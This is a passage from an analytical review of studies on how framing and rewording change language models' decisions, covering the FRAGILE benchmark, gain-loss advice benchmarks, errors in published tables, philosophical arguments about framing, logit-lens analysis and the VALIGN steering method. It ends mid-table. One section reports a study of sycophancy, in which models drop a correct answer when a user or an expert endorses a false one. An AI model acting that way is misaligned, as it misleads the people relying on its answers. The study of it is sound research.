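The eight models come from five developers, so one company's training probably doesn't explain the order. But all eight answered cases from the same sources, with frames from the same generators, so a flaw in the frames would affect every row.

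These are raw flip rates. The published tables give paraphrase baselines only for the three main models, so some of the differences between the other five may come from ordinary instability rather than framing.

The gap between time and experiential frames comes largely from medical triage. Without the medical cases, and with the other sources weighted equally, the three smaller models flip about 38 percent of choices under value frames, 15 percent under time frames and 12 percent under experiential frames. The two closed models flip 35, 15 and 9 percent. Value frames still flip far more choices than the other two, but the gap between time and experiential frames shrinks from 11 points to 4 in the smaller models and from 14 to 6 in the closed ones.

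### The same cases under all three frames

Hwang and colleagues also compared the frames on matching cases from the three main models, using L1 distances instead of flips. They included only sources with all three kinds of frame, which excluded both medical sources. They used a Friedman test, which ranks the three frames within each case, to check whether one tends to rank higher than the others. They then compared the frames in pairs with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

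| Difference in mean L1 distance | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value minus time | 0.174 | 0.331 | 0.419 |
| Value minus experiential | 0.115 | 0.375 | 0.423 |
| Time minus experiential | −0.059 | 0.044 | 0.004 |

Value frames cause the largest shifts in all three models, but the second-largest varies by model. Experiential frames shift Llama's probabilities more than time frames do, while time frames shift Mistral's more. Qwen's difference between the two, 0.004, is the only one that isn't statistically significant. When Llama's medical cases are included, time frames have a slightly larger mean distance than experiential frames (0.283 against 0.260), so that lead seems to depend on triage.

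Ranking the frames by distance can give a different order than ranking them by flips, because distance doesn't show the direction of a shift. If an experiential frame raises the probability of the model's first choice from 60 to 90 percent, the L1 distance is 0.6 but the choice doesn't flip. A much smaller shift in the other direction can flip the choice when the two options are almost equally likely. This probably explains why, outside medicine, time frames flip almost three times as many of Qwen's choices as experiential frames do, even though the average distances are nearly equal.

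In another set of tests, Hwang and colleagues found that the average L1 distance under each frame was greater than zero for every model. These tests add little because an L1 distance can't be negative, so any variation makes the average positive. Plain paraphrases would probably pass them too.

### Frames of unequal size

The frames in the ranking are not directly comparable because a value frame rewrites the whole situation, a time frame rewrites both options, and an experiential frame rewrites only the option that the model rejected.

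A time frame changes both options, while an experiential frame changes only the rejected one. Hwang and colleagues say they left the preferred option unchanged in experiential frames because its flat version was indistinguishable from the original wording. A fairer comparison would also include a time frame that changes only the rejected option. If that frame flipped about as many choices as an experiential frame, changing both options would explain why time frames flip more choices.

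The value and time frames also use medical cases from different sources. A partial check is possible for the closed models because Hwang and colleagues test them with both value and experiential frames on the same medical source. GPT-4o-mini flips 49.0 percent of these choices under value frames and 14.3 percent under experiential frames, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite flips 45.0 and 23.3 percent. In at least these two models, value frames therefore flip more choices than experiential frames even when the medical source is the same.

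The effects of different frames don't simply add up. Llama-3.1-8B flips 39.9 percent of choices with a value frame alone, but only 28.1 percent when a value frame and an experiential frame appear together, and 30.6 percent when a value frame and a time frame do. The combined test may have used a different mix of cases, or the second frame may have distracted from the first.

### The 86 percent result

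Hwang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B to see whether their findings extend to larger models. It has about nine times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as Llama-3.1-8B. They report that it flipped its decision in 84.7 percent of cases under value frames, 87.2 percent under time frames and 86.4 percent under experiential frames, an average of 86.1 percent.

Noise can't produce these figures, because on average it flips at most half of a model's choices. A flip rate of 86 percent would require systematic reversal. If the chance of A is p under the base prompt and q under the frame, the chance of a flip is

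p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)

For example, a model that gives one answer 92 percent of the time would have to give the opposite answer 92 percent of the time under the frame. Even a slightly more vivid description could then reverse most of the model's firm decisions.

The reported probability shifts don't fit such strong reversals. In 49 percent of all cases, the answer flipped but the L1 distance was below 0.3, which is likely only if the model was close to undecided under both prompts. Under time frames, the 70B model's average distance was 0.416, similar to 0.410 for Mistral-7B and 0.445 for Qwen2.5-7B. Yet it flipped two to four times as often as those two models, which flipped 23.0 and 37.9 percent of their choices, respectively.

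The published table also contains an error. Each case belongs to exactly one of four groups, defined by whether the decision flips and how large the shift is, so each row should add up to 100 percent. The rows add up to 151.5, 136.4 and 140.1 percent. For value frames, the table gives the share of cases with no flip and a small shift as 56.3 percent, but the text gives 4.7 percent, which would bring the row's total to 99.9 percent. The table seems to have swapped this figure with the same model's figure after treatment with VALIGN, Hwang and colleagues' method for reducing flips.

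Correcting the swap doesn't lower the flip rate, and it makes the result stranger. Correcting all three rows to add up to 100 would leave only about 4 percent of cases with a small shift and no flip, and more than nine in ten of the cases with a small shift would be flips.

One possible cause is a mix-up of the option labels. FRAGILE has a second copy of every case with A and B swapped. If the program compared answers across the two copies, a model that kept choosing the same option would change its letter and seem to flip. The 86 percent would then be the share of choices that stayed the same, and the real flip rate would be 14 percent. The ordinary L1 distances would fit this explanation only if the program matched the options correctly when calculating them. This is a guess, and checking it would require the individual answers.

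The 70B result is therefore not good evidence that larger models are more sensitive to framing. It also doesn't support Hwang and colleagues' claim that their pattern holds in larger models, since value frames have the lowest flip rate of the three frames in the 70B model.

### Does size make a model steadier?

The other models in FRAGILE show no clear trend with size. Among the three that Hwang and colleagues call smaller, Ministral-8B flips most overall (32.0 percent) and Qwen3-4B flips least (23.8 percent). Ministral-8B isn't smaller than the main models, and the models differ in training as well as size.

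*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) was better designed to measure the effect of model size. It tested 56 versions of openly available models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on factual questions. (Sycophancy means going along with a user at the expense of accuracy.) Each question had a true answer and a plausible false one, and the analysis included only questions where the model initially preferred the true answer. The study then added one of 13 short statements to the prompt.

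Eight of these statements endorsed the false answer. An endorsement from an expert flipped 55 percent of answers, one from a random person flipped 46 percent, and one from a majority flipped 21 percent. When the user believed the false answer, the flip rate rose from 17 percent if the user was very unsure to 47 percent if the user was very sure. The other five statements had a social element but endorsed no answer. For example, the user claimed to be a professor, or offered a reward without saying which answer would earn it. Each of the five flipped less than 1 percent of answers.

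Endorsements are not framing effects, because an expert's opinion is new evidence even when it is wrong. But the undirected statements suggest that social wording alone has little effect when a model can already answer the question correctly. The rates are near zero partly because De Marez and colleagues calculated flips from the model's probabilities and averaged them over both orders of the options, which removes sampling noise and most position bias.

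They explain flips through a margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers the truth before any pressure:

margin = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The answer flips when pressure lowers the margin below zero. Suppose a statement reduces the margin by 1. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 90 percent starts with a margin of 2.2, so it keeps its answer, but the probability falls to 77 percent. A model at 60 percent starts with a margin of 0.4, so its answer flips as the probability falls to 36 percent. The same pressure flips close decisions more easily, as Huang and Zhang found with moral stories.

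De Marez and colleagues found that a model's vulnerability depended mainly on its size. Size also changed the effect of instruction tuning, which could make small models less robust but usually made large ones more robust. Larger models had wider margins, and among the tuned models they were also harder to sway.

It is unclear whether this applies to FRAGILE. Larger models store more facts, which widens their margins on factual questions. But many moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so larger models could still have narrow margins on them.

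### Gain-loss frames in newer models

Gain-loss frames allow a stricter test because the two versions express the same probability. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* introduced FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a benchmark of 240 invented decisions about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that the investment will not lead to one. Each decision appears with four probabilities of success (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent), each in gain, loss and neutral versions, which makes 2,880 prompts.

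Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" on each prompt. They also gave a brief explanation and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4 percent), but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63 percent). In 1,301 comparisons, the model was uncertain under the gain frame and said "no" under the loss frame. In 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two changes make up 92 percent of the differences, and both make the model less favorable to acting. This is good evidence of a directional effect because every decision appeared in both versions, regardless of the model's first answer.

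The loss frame raised risk ratings most when success was unlikely. The average rating rose by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent, but by 0.11 points when it was 80 percent. Three people also rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which frame had produced each response. They found that responses to loss frames described the action as riskier and contained more direct guidance.

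Random variation between repeats of the same prompt explains only a small part of the 32.4 percent. In a smaller test with three models and 32 decisions, reworded to sound more conversational, repeating the same prompt changed the answer 7.1 percent of the time, while switching between the gain and loss versions changed it 34.3 percent of the time. Both figures count any change among the three answers, so the 7.1 percent can't be used to estimate how much of the 0.63 percent of direct reversals is random.

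| Model | Any change of recommendation | Reversal between "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini changes its recommendation far more often than any other model here, yet in FRAGILE it has the lowest flip rate of the eight models under all three frames. The answer formats differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to call a model robust to framing after testing only one kind of frame.

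The order of the models also depends on the wording of the test. With the conversational prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 32.0 percent of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1 percent, which reverses their order in the table. That test used a much smaller set of decisions, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### What happens without "uncertain"?

FRAGILE's overall flip rate of 28.6 percent for Llama is not directly comparable to the 32.4 percent in FRAMEBENCH-HPS. FRAGILE counts only complete reversals between two options, whereas 98 percent of the changes in FRAMEBENCH-HPS involve "uncertain".

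If models couldn't answer "uncertain", the number of reversals would depend on how they resolved their uncertainty. Suppose a model answers "uncertain" under the gain frame and "no" under the loss frame. If it had to choose "yes" or "no", it might say "no" under both frames, which would count as no change, or "yes" under the gain frame, which would count as a complete reversal.

The published counts give a rough idea of the range. If every uncertain answer became the same as the answer under the other frame, only the 42 direct reversals would remain, or 0.63 percent. If every uncertain answer became the opposite, all 2,153 changes would be reversals, or 32.4 percent. A coin toss for each uncertain answer would give

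(42 + 2,111 / 2) / 6,644 = 16.5 percent

where 2,111 is the number of changes that involve "uncertain". Comparisons in which the model was uncertain under both frames could add further reversals, so even 32.4 percent is not a true upper limit. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* had no forced-choice condition, so the actual figure is unknown.

A forced choice can make a model look more or less stable than its advice would be. A model that is almost evenly divided might flip between frames when it has to pick an option, even if it could answer "uncertain" under both when the format allowed it. A model that would move from "yes" to "uncertain" might still answer "yes" both times, which hides a change that a user would notice. Someone deciding whether to invest their savings would probably act differently after "uncertain" than after "yes".

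A study could separate these possibilities by running the same cases in both formats. If most flips in FRAGILE became "uncertain" under one frame or both, they would mainly reflect the pressure to choose. If they remained reversals between A and B, they would be a more serious problem.

### From almost no effect to a near-total reversal

Reframing a case doesn't always change many decisions, even when models are forced to choose. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gave eleven models short cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice, and asked for a decision with a brief rationale. The framing test restated facts more positively or negatively, for example as "95% of patients survived" or "5% of patients died". This changed 5.0 percent of decisions on average. Trivial edits, such as changing punctuation or replacing one word with a synonym, also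 changed about 5 percent, so there was no clear framing effect overall.

Finance was the exception, with a flip rate of 20.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13.9 to 28.9). The other nine fields average 3.3 percent if all ten are weighted equally. One reason may be that some finance cases had a middle option. In an example about an analyst's prestige, a model changes its answer from "buy" to "hold", which is closer to uncertainty than to a reversal.

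Across the eleven models, the share of decisions that flipped under framing ranged from zero for GLM-5 to 10 percent for Qwen3-32B. It was 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 percent for GPT-5.2. Each model answered only about 100 framing cases, so one percentage point is roughly one decision, and small differences between models mean little.

Several things could explain why these rates are so much lower than FRAGILE's. Most of the models are more capable, and they gave a rationale instead of a single letter. Basu and Chakraborty also didn't direct the frames against each model's first choice. And their cases may have contained enough detail to make most decisions clear, leaving few that were close enough for wording to change.

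Wang and Zhang (2026) found the opposite result with a voting problem in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked models to imagine that every living person must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die if fewer than half of all people choose B. One wording says "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other says that everyone will survive if more than half choose B.

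Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 answers under the wording about individual survival and in 39 of 40 under the wording about everyone's survival, a shift of 90 percentage points. The shift was 89 points for Llama models and 65 for GPT models. Grok models shifted by 18 points, which was not statistically significant.

Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent, but each leaves a different outcome implicit. In the wording about everyone, the reader must infer that people who choose A survive if A wins, and in the wording about the individual, that everyone survives if B wins. Models may therefore have responded to which outcome was explicit, and answering only "A" or "B" gave them no room to write out the other.

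Each model answered each wording only five times, and Wang and Zhang pooled the answers by family, so the answers within a family are not independent. The totals also don't match the list of models. The list includes six Claude models, which should give 30 answers per wording, but the reported total is 40. These problems probably don't explain a shift of 90 points, but they make the order of the families unreliable.

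### Models without results

Hwang and colleagues tested no model released in 2026. They used two models from that year, gpt-5.4-nano and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, to write frames, but did not measure how the frames affected them. The closed models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are older and belong to their developers' cheaper lines.

Two Claude models from 2026 have been tested on gain-loss or positive-negative wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 22.8 percent of comparisons in FRAMEBENCH-HPS, and Claude Opus 4.6 changed its decision in 2 percent of the framing cases in Basu and Chakraborty's study. The gap between these rates is weak evidence that the models themselves differ, because they could answer "uncertain" in one test but were asked for a decision in the other.

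The newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models tested by name in these five studies are GPT-5.2, the two Claude 4.6 versions and Gemini 3 Flash, so the studies don't show how any of the frames affects newer models from these three developers. Huang and Zhang tested the later Claude Sonnet 5, but they tested the effect of pushback from a user, not framing.

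## Do the framed versions describe the same decision, and should the answer stay the same?

A changed answer counts against a model only if the framed case is still the same decision and the new wording gives no good reason to choose differently. Hwang and colleagues check the first condition by having a model and three annotators score how well the rewrites preserve the facts, but their published examples cast doubt on those scores. They assume the second condition, though psychologists and philosophers disagree about when wording can be a reason to choose differently.

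### Three rewrites with full marks

Hwang and colleagues print one example of each kind of frame and describe the three examples as representative. Each example received the maximum score of 20 on criteria that include fact preservation.

| Case | Base text | Framed text | Has a relevant fact changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sacrifice (value frame) | The act "could prevent" a disaster, and the information is certain | The act "will prevent" it | No |
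| | The disaster "might extinguish" civilization | The disaster is "certain and absolute", and the alternative is annihilation | Yes |
| | Other ways to stop the disaster may exist | The sacrifice is "the one action" that will work | Yes |
| | The cost falls on the child and the family | There is "a grave personal cost" | Yes |
| Public budget (time frame) | The money meets "immediate needs" | The money meets "enduring needs" | Yes |
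| Judge in court (experiential frame) | "You must stop immediately" | "You halt right there, mid-sentence" | Slightly |

Replacing "could prevent" with "will prevent" does not change the decision, because the next sentence of the base text already makes clear that the sacrifice would stop the disaster.

That certainty applies to the act, not to the size of the disaster. If the chance of extinction rises from, say, 10 percent to nearly 100, the sacrifice saves about ten times as many lives on average. The model still has just two options, but killing a child is easier to defend if nothing else would prevent the disaster. And once the text no longer mentions the family, the "personal cost" could even be the narrator's own. All of these changes strengthen the case for the sacrifice, so a model that refuses at first and then agrees may simply be responding to a stronger argument.

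The budget rewrite changes what the money is for, although the rules for time frames allow only a change in how far away the consequences seem. Feeding people who are hungry this week is a different policy from running a food program for years, even if both count as "food, shelter, and healthcare". The long-term framing is applied to the option the model preferred, so if the model chose to deal with an emergency, the rewrite removes that emergency.

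The judge example is a milder case. The model must choose which of two duties to meet, and in the framed text the judge has already begun to meet one of them. But the obligation level stays the same, so the prompt still conveys the urgency.

Under the scoring rubric, a rewrite can score a 4 or 5 only if it alters at most one detail, so the sacrifice rewrite should score at most a 3. If the lack of alternatives counts as a central fact, the rewrite should score a 2, which would have excluded it from the benchmark.

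### What the fact-preservation scores measure

Three examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens in more than 700,000 rewrites. The human annotators were stricter than gpt-4.1-mini on two of the three frames, so the average scores are less reassuring than they look. For changed facts, the annotators took an average of 0.28 points off time frames, about five times the model's 0.06, and 0.24 points off experiential frames, compared with the model's 0.08. The model was slightly stricter only on value frames, where it took off 0.56 points and the annotators took off 0.49. The annotators scored a sample, so some of the difference may come from which texts they saw.

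The correlation of 0.62 between the model's scores and the human ones is moderate, and it may overstate how well the model judges individual frames. The model and the humans both gave value frames the lowest scores. If Hwang and colleagues pooled the three types of frame, this alone would produce some correlation, even if the model's scores didn't distinguish faithful value frames from unfaithful ones.

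A bigger problem is that the annotators and the model used the same rubric, which doesn't count shifts in time or value-laden wording as changes of fact. Their agreement therefore shows only that they apply this rule in similar ways. The rule may be wrong, since it doesn't count the phrase "enduring needs" as a change of fact.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used a stricter check, which was practical because its gain-loss frames differ only in how they state a probability. A program confirmed that the two probabilities in each pair added up to 1. Two annotators then read both versions of all 240 decisions and looked for any extra hint about severity or value. The researchers revised any that failed and had them reviewed again. The rewrite in the sacrifice example would have failed this check because it ends by describing the threat as "undeniable".

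FRAGILE is too large for people to read in full, but they could check a sample without rating anything. Some readers would see only the base text and others only the framed text. Both groups would answer the same factual questions, such as whether there is another way to stop the disaster, who bears the cost, and when people need the money. If the two groups give different answers, the texts describe different decisions.

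### Why a choice should survive retelling

Suppose that a rewrite passes this check. Should the answer stay the same?

Logic alone doesn't settle whether the answer should stay the same, because these are emphasis frames. Kühberger notes in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) that researchers have not treated the effects of such frames as irrational. The case for invariance in FRAGILE therefore has to be based on control and fairness.

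If a model's decision depends on how a case is worded, whoever words the case has some control over the decision. The parties to a lawsuit, for example, could test phrasings on a copy of the model. They could also steer the decision by selecting facts, and nobody wants a model that ignores facts. But an opponent can expose a false claim or supply a missing fact, while a misleading emphasis is much harder to refute.

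The fairness argument is that two people with the same claim should get the same answer. People often accept a coin toss as a fair way to settle a close call, even though it also treats like cases differently. But a coin gives both people the same chance, while a model that follows the wording favors whoever has the better writer. This unfairness seems decisive when people compete for something, such as a hospital bed or a court ruling. It matters less when someone asks for advice about their own life, since nobody else loses if the advice depends on how they told the story.

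### Why wording can be a reason

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the two versions are information-equivalent as well as logically equivalent. Two versions are information-equivalent when a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

Ordinary speech often fails this condition. Kühberger explains that speakers tend to describe something by a property when there is more of it than they expected, so a "half full" cup was probably empty before. The same may apply to ground beef, which people rate more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". An older explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations, which would make the preference a bias. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the alternative, that "75% lean" implies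 ground beef is usually less lean. If so, a shopper who prefers that label is responding to real information. Leong (2017) calls this a rational account of framing.

Language models learned from text by people who usually chose their words for a reason, so it makes sense for a model to treat emphasis as a clue. If a nurse's report begins with the old man and barely mentions the school, the nurse may know that he is in poor condition.

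Such a clue is only as reliable as the speaker. In FRAGILE, a program, not a nurse, selects the wording because it opposes the model's first choice. Any inference about what the writer knows would therefore be wrong, even if it seems reasonable from the prompt alone. In a lawsuit, the speaker wants the reader to draw the inference, so a sensible reader discounts it. Information leakage can excuse a flip when the speaker is knowledgeable and has no stake in the answer, but it is a poor excuse when the speaker is trying to persuade the reader.

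The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further. In his main example, which Kühberger summarizes, Agamemnon has to decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He can describe the act as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter. Bermúdez argues that Agamemnon can rationally judge it differently under the two descriptions, even though he knows they refer to the same act, because each description brings out a different reason. The sacrifice case in FRAGILE has nearly the same structure.

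Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon is drawn to one aspect of the act and horrified by another, much as a buyer may love a house and hate its price. This is an ordinary trade-off, so he has to weigh the two aspects and reach one decision, which shouldn't depend on which description he heard last. Kühberger also doubts that the argument extends to logically equivalent statements, such as a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of failure.

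Weisel and Zultan seem to be right about the final verdict. But their reply doesn't rule out that a frame can draw attention to a reason the chooser had overlooked, and it is sensible to change one's mind because of it. Once the chooser has taken in both descriptions, though, going back to the first one reveals nothing new, so it shouldn't change the choice again.

### Time, values and vividness

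These arguments apply differently to the three frames.

The timing of a harm can be a good reason to change a decision, because a harm a year away leaves time to find another remedy and a harm this week doesn't. If the base text leaves the timing open, "this week" adds a fact, and a model does nothing wrong by using it. A flip is hard to justify when the base text has already settled the timing, because the phrase then adds nothing. The benchmark's flip rate for time frames doesn't separate these cases. In triage, many flips may be responses to an added fact, because "immediately" can imply something about the patient's condition.

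Whether a value frame should change the answer depends on whose decision it is. Someone who asks for advice and dwells on the old man's loneliness may be showing what they care about, and good advice takes that into account. The same emphasis in a court case shows only what the writer cares about, which should not influence the ruling. If models responded to emphasis because it can reveal the asker's values, value frames should have much less effect on Supreme Court cases than on moral dilemmas. But averaged over the three main models, value frames add about 23 points to the paraphrase baseline in Supreme Court cases and about 25 in moral dilemmas, so the models don't seem to distinguish between an adviser's role and a judge's.

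Making an option more vivid gives a model less reason to change its decision than the other frames do. The best argument for vividness is that a concrete description helps a reader grasp what an outcome would be like for the people involved. That argument supports describing both options vividly, but FRAGILE does so only for the option that the model rejected. Experiential frames also flip no more choices than paraphrases do. The larger effects come from the other frames, and they are harder to interpret because changing the decision in response to those frames is sometimes defensible.

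### A consistent answer can still be wrong

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* treats consistency as a form of reliability that is separate from accuracy. The two can come apart completely. Suppose that a share a of a model's first choices are right, that it flips a share r of the right ones under a frame, and that it flips a share w of the wrong ones. With two options, its accuracy under the frame is

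accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

Suppose three models each get 70 percent of cases right at first. The first never flips, so its accuracy stays at 70 percent. The second flips all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, so its flip rate is 30 percent and its accuracy rises to 100 percent. The third also flips in 30 percent of cases, but only where it was right, so its accuracy drops to 40 percent. Ranking by flip rate would put the first model on top and tie the other two.

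A method that reduces flips can also make a model keep giving wrong answers, and the one that Hwang and colleagues propose lowers accuracy in some role conflicts.

In a true dilemma, there are no errors for the formula to count. If it is permissible either to hold the vaccination session or to visit the old man, neither answer is wrong, and neither is choosing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Switching between frames can still reveal a fault, because a bare "A" conveys a preference that the model doesn't have. The honest answer is that the options are about equally good, but a forced choice leaves no way to say so. If the model makes such decisions for many people, the fairness argument also applies, and it would be better to decide by tossing a coin than to let the wording determine the answer.

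### How to test whether the sensitivity is justified

If wording affects a model's answer because the model treats it as a clue, the effect should disappear once the prompt settles what the model would otherwise have to infer. Researchers could test this by running each frame with and without an extra sentence. For a value frame, the sentence could state that a program wrote the description and chose its emphasis at random. The emphasis then carries no information, which is the condition for information equivalence. For a time frame, the sentence could state when both consequences arrive.

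A second test would give the model both descriptions in the same prompt, in either order. In a similar test with people, Kühberger reports, the framing effect in the disease problem disappeared when Druckman described the certain option as 200 people saved and 400 dead.

| Test | If the sensitivity is justified | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Add a sentence that settles what the wording hints at | The frame stops affecting the choice | The frame still affects the choice |
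| Give both descriptions, in both orders | The choice is the same in either order | The choice follows the order |

Both tests need a control in which a fact changes. In the clinic case, the new fact could be that the old man has a week's supply of tablets. A model that chose to visit him should now be more likely to hold the session. Without this control, a model that ignores most of the prompt would pass both tests.

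## What happens inside the model, and what reduces the flips?

A flip rate measures how often a frame changes a model's answer. To learn why the answers change, Hwang and colleagues examined the internal activity of their three main models. They then designed a remedy, VALIGN, that edits this activity. VALIGN lowers flip rates, but a short system prompt (the instructions that set a model's general behavior) achieves part of the same reduction, and nearly all of it for one model.

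### Reading the layers with a logit lens

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a fixed grid of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token.

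The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer. A researcher takes the hidden state h from that layer and multiplies it by the same matrix W:

scores = W × h

The result shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. To measure a frame's effect, Hwang and colleagues look at the lead of the option that the model chose on the base prompt:

lead = score of the first choice − score of the rejected option

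shift = lead under the frame − lead under the base prompt

Suppose the model's original choice leads by 1.5 points on the base prompt and trails by 0.4 under the frame. The shift is −0.4 − 1.5 = −1.9, and the minus sign means the model moved toward the option it had rejected.

Hwang and colleagues calculated this shift at every layer and compared the cases that flipped with those that didn't. In all three models, the shift is nearly the same for both groups in the early and middle layers and differs sharply in the last few. The gap is widest for time frames, at about 0.25 points in Llama and 1 point in Qwen. For value frames, a small gap already appears in the middle layers.

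The late separation between flipped and unflipped cases is less informative than it looks, because they have to differ at the last layer. The lens gives the model's actual output scores there, and if the model has changed its answer, the original answer must have lost its lead by then. A true lack of difference in earlier layers would be more interesting, but the lens can't establish it. Training fits the unembedding matrix to the last layer, so the scores it gives for earlier layers can be misleading. The numbers in a hidden state also tend to grow from layer to layer, and the published formula doesn't correct for this, which makes early differences look small.

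Framing changes the hidden states about two-thirds of the way through each model. Hwang and colleagues built VALIGN from the differences between framed and base hidden states at that depth, which would be zero if framing had no effect there. This contradicts the suggestion in their appendix that framing doesn't change the model's intermediate representations.

Hwang and colleagues observe that flips with a large change in probability and flips with a small one often separate from the unflipped cases in opposite directions. They attribute this to the contrast between near and distant wording, but the strength of the model's initial preference is a simple explanation. A nearly undecided model flips after a small shift in probability, while a model with a firm preference can shift much more and keep its answer. The unflipped cases can therefore have a larger average shift than the flips with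 a small change.

### Which words appear

The lens scores every token, not just "A" and "B", so it can also show which other words gain strength under a frame.

| Frame | Tokens that stand out | Published interpretation | Simpler possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral, "OUT" in Llama | The frame activates a sense of urgency | The framed prompt contains words such as "immediately" |
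| Value | Word fragments, tokens from several languages | The frame reorganizes many values at once | The lens finds nothing readable |
| Experiential | "tie" and "tied" in Llama, "escape" and "silent" in Mistral | The frame makes the model more ambivalent | "Tie" is one of the answers the prompt allows |

The result is clearest for time frames. The word "immediate" appears in Mistral's internal activity just before it answers, so the wording at least reaches the point where the model forms its decision. But a model could represent the word without using it to choose.

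The value frames cause the most flips and have the least readable signal. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is spread across many values and varies with the context. That may be right, but readable words would also be missing if the effect had nothing to do with values, for example if it came from changing the order of the facts.

### What a causal test would need

The lens results are only a correlation, although the conference abstract of *FRAGILE* treats them as confirmation that the frame governs the decision. They show what researchers can read from the hidden states, not what the model uses. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of how gender-associated language affects models, makes the same point about linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a feature in a model's activity.

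A causal test has to change the model's internal activity and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, a researcher runs two versions of a prompt, copies the hidden state at one layer from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. *It's How You Ask* did this with prompts that differed in linguistic style and found the largest effects in layers 0 to 7. This is compatible with a late separation in FRAGILE, because a model can process the wording in early layers and turn it into an answer in later ones.

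*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) is closer to what FRAGILE needs. It used rewrites that reversed a Gemma-3 or Qwen3 model's stance on a topic and tested whether patching restored the original stance. Copying a layer's whole output restored it most reliably, while copying only one component of a layer mostly moved the larger models toward neutrality.

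The same test would work for the clinic case. Suppose a model chooses the vaccination session on the base prompt and the visit to the old man under a time frame. A researcher would copy the hidden state of the last token from the base run into the framed run, one layer at a time, and record which layers make the model choose the session again. As a control, the researcher would copy the state from a paraphrased prompt. To test urgency, the researcher could add an "urgency" direction to the base run and check whether this flips the choice and a random direction of the same size doesn't.

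### How VALIGN works

VALIGN is a three-stage method that combines a prompt with activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs. Hwang and colleagues compare the method to the way people with settled values make steadier decisions.

In the first stage, Hwang and colleagues look for a direction that represents the model's own values. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values guide it. The model then reads a question about which criteria or values it bases its decisions on. The researchers take the hidden state of the last token, remove variation due to writing style, and scale the result to length 1 to get the direction ŵ.

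The second stage looks for directions that respond to time and vividness. For each case, Hwang and colleagues subtract the base hidden state from the framed one:

Δ = h(framed) − h(base)

They do this for near, distant, vivid and flat wording. They then reduce all the differences to four directions, v₁ to v₄, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most.

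The third stage applies to every new case. The model gets the same system prompt, and when it reaches the last token, the program adds the value direction, with its strength set by a number α:

h* = h + αŵ

It then removes whatever part of the result lies along the four directions:

h′ = h* − [(h*·v₁)v₁ + (h*·v₂)v₂ + (h*·v₃)v₃ + (h*·v₄)v₄]

The dot product h*·v₁ measures how far h* extends along v₁, so subtracting that much of v₁ leaves nothing in that direction.

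In an invented example, a hidden state has two numbers, the first of which responds to time wording. The state is (1, 3) on the base prompt and (4, 3.5) under the frame. Adding a value direction of (0, 2) to both gives (1, 5) and (4, 5.5). Then removing the time direction gives (0, 5) and (0, 5.5). The removal erases the difference of 3 in the first number. The value direction doesn't reduce the difference of 0.5 in the second, because it adds the same amount to both runs.

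The value direction can therefore steady the answer only through its effect on later layers. It could make those layers less sensitive to the frame, as intended. But it could also push the model toward one answer so strongly that the frame no longer matters, and a flip rate can't distinguish these two outcomes.

All of this happens at a single layer, which Hwang and colleagues chose by ranking the layers on three criteria: how well each separates flipped from unflipped cases, how far apart it places Schwartz's ten values, and how closely it reproduces the circle in which his theory arranges them. The best layer was 22 in Llama and Mistral and 18 in Qwen. The program edits only the last token, so information about the frame can still reach later layers from the rest of the prompt.

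### Flip rates before and after

The table compares VALIGN with a plain system prompt that appeals to the model's values but doesn't edit its activity. The last column gives the prompt's reduction as a share of VALIGN's.

| Model | No remedy | System prompt only | VALIGN | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
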